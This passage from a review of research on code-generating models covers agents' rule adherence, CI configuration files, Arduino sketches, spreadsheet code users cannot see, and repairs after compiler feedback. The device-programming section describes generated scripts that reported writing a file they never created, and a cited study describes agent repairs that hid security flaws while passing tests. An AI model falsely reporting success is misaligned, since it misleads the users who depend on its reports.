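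Mehralian and colleagues report that their ranking of models by instruction following differs from a ranking by correctness. GPT-5 mini, for example, followed 73% of the instructions given with Python problems, and the larger GPT-5 followed 74%. Since the leading models were often too close to separate statistically, some of the difference between the rankings may be noise. The result still suggests that pass rate alone is not enough for choosing a model when the code must also follow house rules.

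### Coding agents in 2026

A coding agent may have dozens of standing rules, some from its developer and others from the project's files. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) gave 12 frontier models 60 coding jobs with 25 to 35 rules each, and scored every rule the agent had occasion to follow. Claude Opus 4.7 met the most rules, 85.9%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 83.1%. The lowest score was 72.1%. *OctoBench* (2026) tested eight slightly older models in three coding agents and found a similar range, from 80% to 86%.

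Each run in the study by Huang and colleagues produced about 17 verdicts on average. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 86%, so if failures were independent, it would meet all 17 rules in only about 7% of its runs. Clustering of failures probably makes the true figure higher, but a user who needs every rule followed still can't rely on that score.

An agent that obeys a rule might have done the same thing without it. The researchers therefore ran jobs without the rule and used the results, along with their own judgement, to label rules that go against a model's default behaviour. All 12 models scored lower on these rules than overall, by 5.8 points on average. These rules made up about half of the total, so the gap between them and the other rules was about twice as large, at roughly 12 points.

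Omissions, in which the agent didn't do something a rule required, made up 77% of the failures, mainly because most rules require an action. Agents broke these rules only slightly more often (24% of the time) than rules that set a limit or a ban (21%).

### Whether exact format is harder

In the same study, agents followed rules about their output least often. They met 70.9% of these rules, compared with 76.0% for workflow, 79.2% for code style and 82.6% for quantitative limits. Output rules had the lowest rate for 11 of the 12 models. This seems to contradict Tang's result, where output format never failed.

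However, the trouble may not lie in exact text. Agents met rules that software could check by searching for a pattern of characters 86.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for rules that left room for interpretation and needed a language model to judge. The pattern-checked rules are the closest thing in this benchmark to a strict string requirement, though some may be bans on a word, which an agent can satisfy without trying.

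The judge is a serious weakness in this comparison. GPT-5.2 took part in 87% of the verdicts, and when the researchers replaced it with Claude Opus 4.7 on a sample, the two models agreed on only 62% of the 116 comparable verdicts, so differences of a few points between groups of rules could come from the judge. The lower scores on rules that go against a habit are more reliable, because an average gap of 13 points also appears when only software does the checking.

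In *LIFT* (2026), a test of general instruction following, frontier models scored near the maximum on document structure and emoji count, but their scores varied much more on lists, tables, code snippets and capitalization. For weaker models, adding constraints that need a judge lowered scores more than adding constraints that software can verify. This too suggests that exactness alone does not make a requirement hard to follow.

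In these studies, models' habits predict failures better than form does. Models often choose a single file or a JSON reply unprompted, and they seldom get either format wrong. Putting styling in a separate file goes against habit, and models didn't do this most of the time, even though they could. Habit may also explain the missing full stops. Security and optimisation may instead be hard because they can require work that an ordinary working solution doesn't need.

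Current models still struggle with long lists of constraints, whatever their type. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), compliance dropped clearly for nearly all models once a prompt had more than 15 constraints. Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models tended to follow the first items on a list more reliably, while Claude and Gemini models did better on later ones. *ComplexIF* (November 2026) reports that 14 models were far from solving its benchmark, which has separate sets of format and meaning constraints, although a strong model had solved every task while the researchers were building it.

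### Whether reasoning helps

CIFE provides the cleanest comparison because it tests the same Granite model with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the model's strict adherence from 39.3% to 44.9% of tasks and its partial adherence by two percentage points. Strict adherence was 18 points higher for o3-mini than for GPT-4o, but those two models differ in more than reasoning.

Results on MultiCodeIF are less favourable to reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 met 60.4% of the single constraints, and DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, met 61.3%. R1 scored about eight points higher on both algorithms and coding style, but 14 points lower on code quality and 28 points lower on fitting the code to a scenario. Another model judged the results in those last two categories. Reasoning may help most when a requirement is definite enough for the model to check its draft against it.

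## Configuration files, devices and spreadsheets

Much of the code that models write never goes through an autograder. It may set up a company's build system, run on a sensor or fill a column in a spreadsheet. How much harm a mistake does there depends largely on whether the code stops with an error message (a loud failure) or produces a wrong result that nobody notices (a silent failure).

### Configuration files for automated builds

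Many software teams use a continuous integration service, which builds and tests a project each time someone changes the code. The service follows instructions in a configuration file, usually written in YAML, a text format that pairs names with values and uses indentation to show which pairs belong together. Each service recognizes its own set of names and values, so it may be unable to interpret a file even if the YAML is valid.

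For *Doc2CI*, Ghaleb (2026) collected 3,363 task descriptions, each with an example file, from the documentation of GitHub Actions, CircleCI, GitLab CI and Travis CI. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and 14 open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters each wrote a file for every description at temperature 0. All sixteen models are old by the standards of late 2026. The prompt asked for a single minimal, valid configuration without comments or markdown.

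A parser could read 97.1% of the resulting files as YAML, but only 70.8% matched the schema of the service they were meant for. Parsing is a weak check because YAML accepts so much, as two invented lines show:

```python
import yaml

print(yaml.safe_load("Here is a minimal configuration:"))
# {'Here is a minimal configuration': None}
print(yaml.safe_load("python: 3.10"))
# {'python': 3.1}
```

The first line is meant as an introductory sentence, but because it ends in a colon, the parser reads it as a key with an empty value. The second line is meant to select Python 3.10, but the version isn't in quotation marks, so the parser reads it as the number 3.1. A schema that requires text for the version would reject the file, but one that also allows numbers would accept it, and the build would request Python 3.1.

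Some of the schema failures came from the prompt, which asked for a file that was both minimal and valid. On GitHub Actions, only 17.2% of GPT-4o's files matched the schema, compared with 94.8% of GPT-4.1's. GPT-4o took "minimal" literally and usually wrote only the lines the description mentioned. A developer who wanted a few lines to paste into an existing file might have preferred these answers. On the other three services, GPT-4o wrote complete files, and 84% to 92% of them were valid.

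#### What was wrong with the files

For a sample of 385 files, a researcher compared each file with its description and with the example from the documentation. Only 41.3% were usable with trivial edits at most. Another 31.7% needed a real fix, and 27.0% were unusable. The researcher recorded 560 discrepancies:

| Kind of discrepancy | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | 36.1% | The job runs inside a database's container instead of beside it |
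| Omission | 24.1% | A test coverage report is missing from the saved results |
| Problem with the documentation's example | 13.4% | The example is a different kind of file |
| Unrequested addition | 13.0% | An invented build step |
| Invalid file | 12.9% | GitHub Actions syntax in a CircleCI file |
| Surface variation | 0.5% | A renamed job |

A few files (2.3%) were empty, repetitive, stubs, or prose instead of YAML. Almost all came from CodeLlama models, which tended to begin their output with a phrase such as "Here is a minimal".

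The sample contains about the same number of files from each model, including CodeLlama, which few developers now use. It therefore shows the range of faults but not how often a user would encounter them.

Most of the discrepancies would pass schema validation. In a typical case, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a valid GitLab file that saved some build results but left out the coverage report specified in the description. The build would finish normally, and the team might not notice until someone looked for the report. Invalid files accounted for 12.8% of the discrepancies in files from the smallest models and 7.7% in files from the largest open ones.

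Ghaleb then gave two models the validator's error message and one chance to correct each invalid file. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B made 67% of its invalid files valid, and the 7B version 48%. Many files had only a missing or misplaced key, which the message identified. But the validator checks files only against the schema, so a repaired file could still lack a step the user had requested.

### Programs for small devices

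Morabito and Wu (2025), in *When the Code Autopilot Breaks*, had language models write software for an Arduino, a small programmable circuit board. The work had three stages: preparing data, converting a trained machine-learning model to a compact form, and writing the board's program, called a sketch. The sketch had to read a colour sensor and use the trained model to classify what was in front of the sensor. It counted as a success only if it compiled, ran without errors and performed this task.

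GPT-4o routinely succeeded more than 90% of the time in the first two stages, but most of its sketches failed. Its sketches worked 30% of the time when the prompt gave the task in plain text and the specifications and guidelines in JSON, 25% when everything was in JSON, and 15% when the guidelines were in a separate Markdown block. The content was the same each time, so the layout may have mattered, though a small test can also produce gaps this large by chance. Codestral 22B, the best of the open models, succeeded about 11% of the time.

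Many of the failures were easy to detect. Some sketches contained a stray backtick, which stopped the compiler. Others had malformed or missing headers (the lines that make a library's functions available) or used sensor settings that the program had never defined. Some open models mixed explanations with the code, or offered several versions for the user to choose from, so the software could not extract a program.

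Other faults appeared only when the code ran on the device. One sketch had the right headers and structure and compiled without errors, but it ran a routine for the colour sensor and never used the trained model. A compiler can't detect this, because a program that only reads a sensor is valid.

In the data stage, some scripts printed a success message and reported the path of a new file that they had never written. The next stage then stopped when it tried to open the file. The cause of such a failure is harder to trace because the error appears in a later stage than the mistake. Checking for the file as soon as the script ends would trace the problem to the data stage.

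Morabito and Wu also sorted more than 200 failed attempts per model by cause and found that syntax errors and failures to produce compilable code were the most common. They worked from logs, which record error messages, so their counts probably understate failures that may leave no message, such as a sketch that runs but skips the trained model.

### Spreadsheet users who could not see the code

Someone who never sees the code has even less information to work with. Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, built an Excel add-in that sent a user's request to the 2021 Codex model, ran the Python code it returned and put the result in the spreadsheet without displaying the code. Twenty-four people used it for three tasks, including calculating the average length of each astronaut's space missions.

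The participants made 293 requests. The researchers read the hidden code and sorted the failures into four groups: technical failures, wrong input columns, errors in the form of the output, and logic errors. Technical failures, in which Codex wrote no code or the code could not run, affected 55 requests. Users could tell that these requests had failed, but they saw only a general error message.

Output errors included extra, missing and overwritten columns. One participant asked for one column showing whether a house had a basement, had been renovated and was built after 1970. Codex instead added three columns, one for each condition. These columns contained the information, but the user could see at once that its form was wrong.

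A logic error can be much harder to see. Once, when asked for the astronauts' average hours per mission, Codex wrote a list of numbers straight into the column instead of calculating them. The first three were right, so a user who checked only those rows would have missed the error in the fourth. That astronaut had spent 814 hours in space over four missions, an average of 203.5, but the column gave 407.

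In another attempt, Codex counted the commas in the list of missions and added one, which is a sensible method, but left out a pair of brackets. This shortened version uses the figures for the first astronaut:

```python
hours = 3307
missions = "STS-119 (Discovery), ISS-31/32 (Soyuz)"

print(hours / missions.count(",") + 1)     # 3308.0
print(hours / (missions.count(",") + 1))   # 1653.5
```

Leaving out two characters doubles the answer. This error is as small as a missing full stop, but it changes the calculation rather than the look of a line, and Python accepts both versions.

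Liu and colleagues note that the type of failure was "not necessarily apparent to the user", but they did not test whether participants could tell an output error from a logic error. All 24 participants eventually completed every task, though the tables had only about 25 rows and participants knew they were testing a prototype. In an earlier trial, five other people had no help with phrasing, and they reworded a failed request twice on average before giving up. One wondered whether plurals or capital letters were to blame. A user who cannot see the code may look for a formatting problem when the fault is in the logic.

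Half of the 24 participants saw the code translated into editable steps in plain English. One noticed from the steps that Codex had counted the Super Bowls played in New Orleans instead of those the city's team had won. The participant with the missing brackets added them to the English step and ran it again. The translation did not significantly reduce the number of attempts, but it helped participants recognise when an answer was partly right.

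### The same mistake in four languages

Whether a mistake raises an error or goes unnoticed can depend on the programming language. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, analysed 86,726 programs that failed to compile or stopped with a runtime error. Seven models, most of them small or from earlier generations, had written the programs in C++, C, Java and Rust for 1,651 contest-style problems. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the errors by cause. Its labels exactly matched human experts' labels in 81% to 91% of sampled cases, depending on the language and type of error.

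The table gives the number of errors that occurred while programs were running, for the standard prompt:

| Error | C++ | C | Java | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread input | 69 | 36 | 1,045 | 1,264 |
| Number too large for its type | 62 | 145 | 220 | 2,508 |
| All errors while running | 1,616 | 2,955 | 4,051 | 5,700 |

The models attempted the same problems in each language, so they are unlikely to have misread the input format 18 times as often in Rust as in C++. Nogueira and colleagues attribute the gap to how each language reads input. The usual C and C++ functions skip spaces and empty lines, whereas Java and Rust programs tend to keep the line structure and stop if a line doesn't contain the expected data.

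Python can imitate both. Suppose that a file has one rainfall figure per day and that an empty line means no measurement:

```python
text = "5\n\n7\n9"

print([int(x) for x in text.split()])       # [5, 7, 9]
print([int(x) for x in text.split("\n")])   # ValueError
```

Neither version accounts for missing measurements. The first skips the empty line, as a C++ program would, so the third day's figure moves to the second day without an error message. The second tries to convert the empty line to a number and stops with an error, as a Java or Rust program would.

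The study left out programs that ran and gave wrong answers, so it doesn't show how many of the C++ programs failed silently. Some were probably correct, because skipping a line break does no harm when a program expects two numbers on one line and gets them on two.

Oversized numbers follow a similar pattern. The largest value of Java's ordinary integer type is 2,147,483,647, and adding one gives −2,147,483,648 without warning. In Rust, a program still in development stops with an error instead, which explains most of the 2,508 cases. By default, Rust leaves this check out of the finished version, so a fault that no test triggers can occur without an error after release.

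#### Repairs after an error message

Six of the models received the test results for their failed programs and had up to two more attempts. The ranges below cover the different types of error:

| | Error remained | Error gone, but tests failed | All tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation errors | 2.2–33.7% | 53.5–83.7% | 5.3–15.4% |
| Errors while running | 62.5–75.3% | 20.1–33.9% | 3.6–9.9% |

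Feedback usually removed a compilation error but seldom led to a correct program. For example, a missing import needs only one extra line, but only 12.4% of the programs with this error went on to pass every test.

These rates look much worse than the 48% and 67% in Ghaleb's repair test, mainly because the two studies count different things. Ghaleb counted a file as repaired when the validator accepted it. By a similar standard, the models in the error study removed between 66% and 98% of compilation errors.

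When a program had crashed, feedback was at least two and a half times as likely to lead to a wrong answer as to a correct program. The study's tests caught those wrong answers, but for a user without tests, the repair would have replaced a visible error with a wrong answer and no warning. A current agent that can run its code many times should do better, but it also needs a way to detect wrong answers.

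### Which check detects which failure

A parser checks whether a text follows the grammar of its language, and a type system checks code roughly as a schema checks data. Tests check more by running the program, and a human reviewer can compare it with what the user wanted.

| Failure | Checks it passes | Check that can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Stray backtick in a sketch | None | Parser |
| GitHub Actions syntax in a CircleCI file | Parser | Schema |
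| A Java operator used on incompatible kinds of number | Parser | Type system |
| Reported file that the script never wrote | Parser | Test that the file exists |
| Sketch that never uses its trained model | Parser, type system | Test on the device with known objects |
| Average calculated without brackets | Parser | Test with a known answer, or a person who reads the formula |
| Missing coverage report | Parser, schema | Person who compares the file with the request |

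A failure passes all of these checks if no test covers it and the reviewer overlooks it. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) documents 170 confirmed silent security failures across 1,030 runs of code-repair agents, using seven agent frameworks. Tests and a review by a language model were not enough to detect them. The tasks came from security datasets, so the proportion is weak evidence about ordinary programming. The researchers recommend giving reviewers security-scanning tools and checking every file that an agent produces, not only the main one it was asked to repair.

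Initial checks also miss most failures in larger programs. In *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to write whole applications modelled on 38 real Python projects. Of the failures, 17.2% prevented the tests from starting and 82.8% appeared once the code was running, though many of the latter were easy to notice, such as crashes and timeouts.

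One failure involved both exact characters and behaviour. A program that DeepSeek-V3 wrote to convert text to web pages produced `&lt;b&gt;` where the tests expected the tag `<b>`. Both versions parse without error, but a browser shows the words after `<b>` in bold, while it displays `&lt;b&gt;` on the page as the literal text `<b>`.

Unstated requirements also cause failures here. On one project, GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.17 to 0.67 when the prompt specified the modules the tests would use. Most of the original failures had come from mismatched names and entry points, not from the application's behaviour.

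### A minor cost or a warning sign

Formatting failures can seem minor in practical work. A parser or schema check catches them almost instantly, the model can often correct them from the error message, and constrained decoding can prevent some of them. Because they are easy to notice, they seldom lead anyone to rely on a wrong result.

This argument works well for configuration files, where the service publishes a schema. It works less well where nobody has written down the required form. For example, no schema specifies which columns a spreadsheet user wanted or what a sketch should do with a sensor reading. The check must also happen before anyone uses the output.

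On a more worried view, a visible slip suggests that the model may have dropped something else. The repair rates give this some support, since most programs still failed their tests after the compilation error was fixed. A developer who fixed only the reported error would often still have a faulty program. But hard problems lead to more errors of every kind. To show that a compilation error is itself a warning sign, the researchers would have had to compare these programs with ones that compiled on the first try, on the same problems and from the same models.

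Ghaleb's training experiment suggests that a model's output can also improve in content while getting worse in form. After further training on the documentation's examples, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reproduced the expected file exactly 17.3% of the time, up from 1.9%, but the share of its files that matched the schema fell from 81.0% to 56.7%. Many of the examples were fragments, and the model had learned to leave out the surrounding lines that a complete file needs. An invalid file from this model was therefore weak evidence that it had misunderstood the task.

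When a quick check fails, the model can correct the reported error and carry on if formatting failures are only a minor inconvenience, but someone should also review the rest of the output if they are a warning sign. For models like those in the error study, the additional review is safer, because at most about 15% of the programs with any given type of compilation error ended up passing every test.
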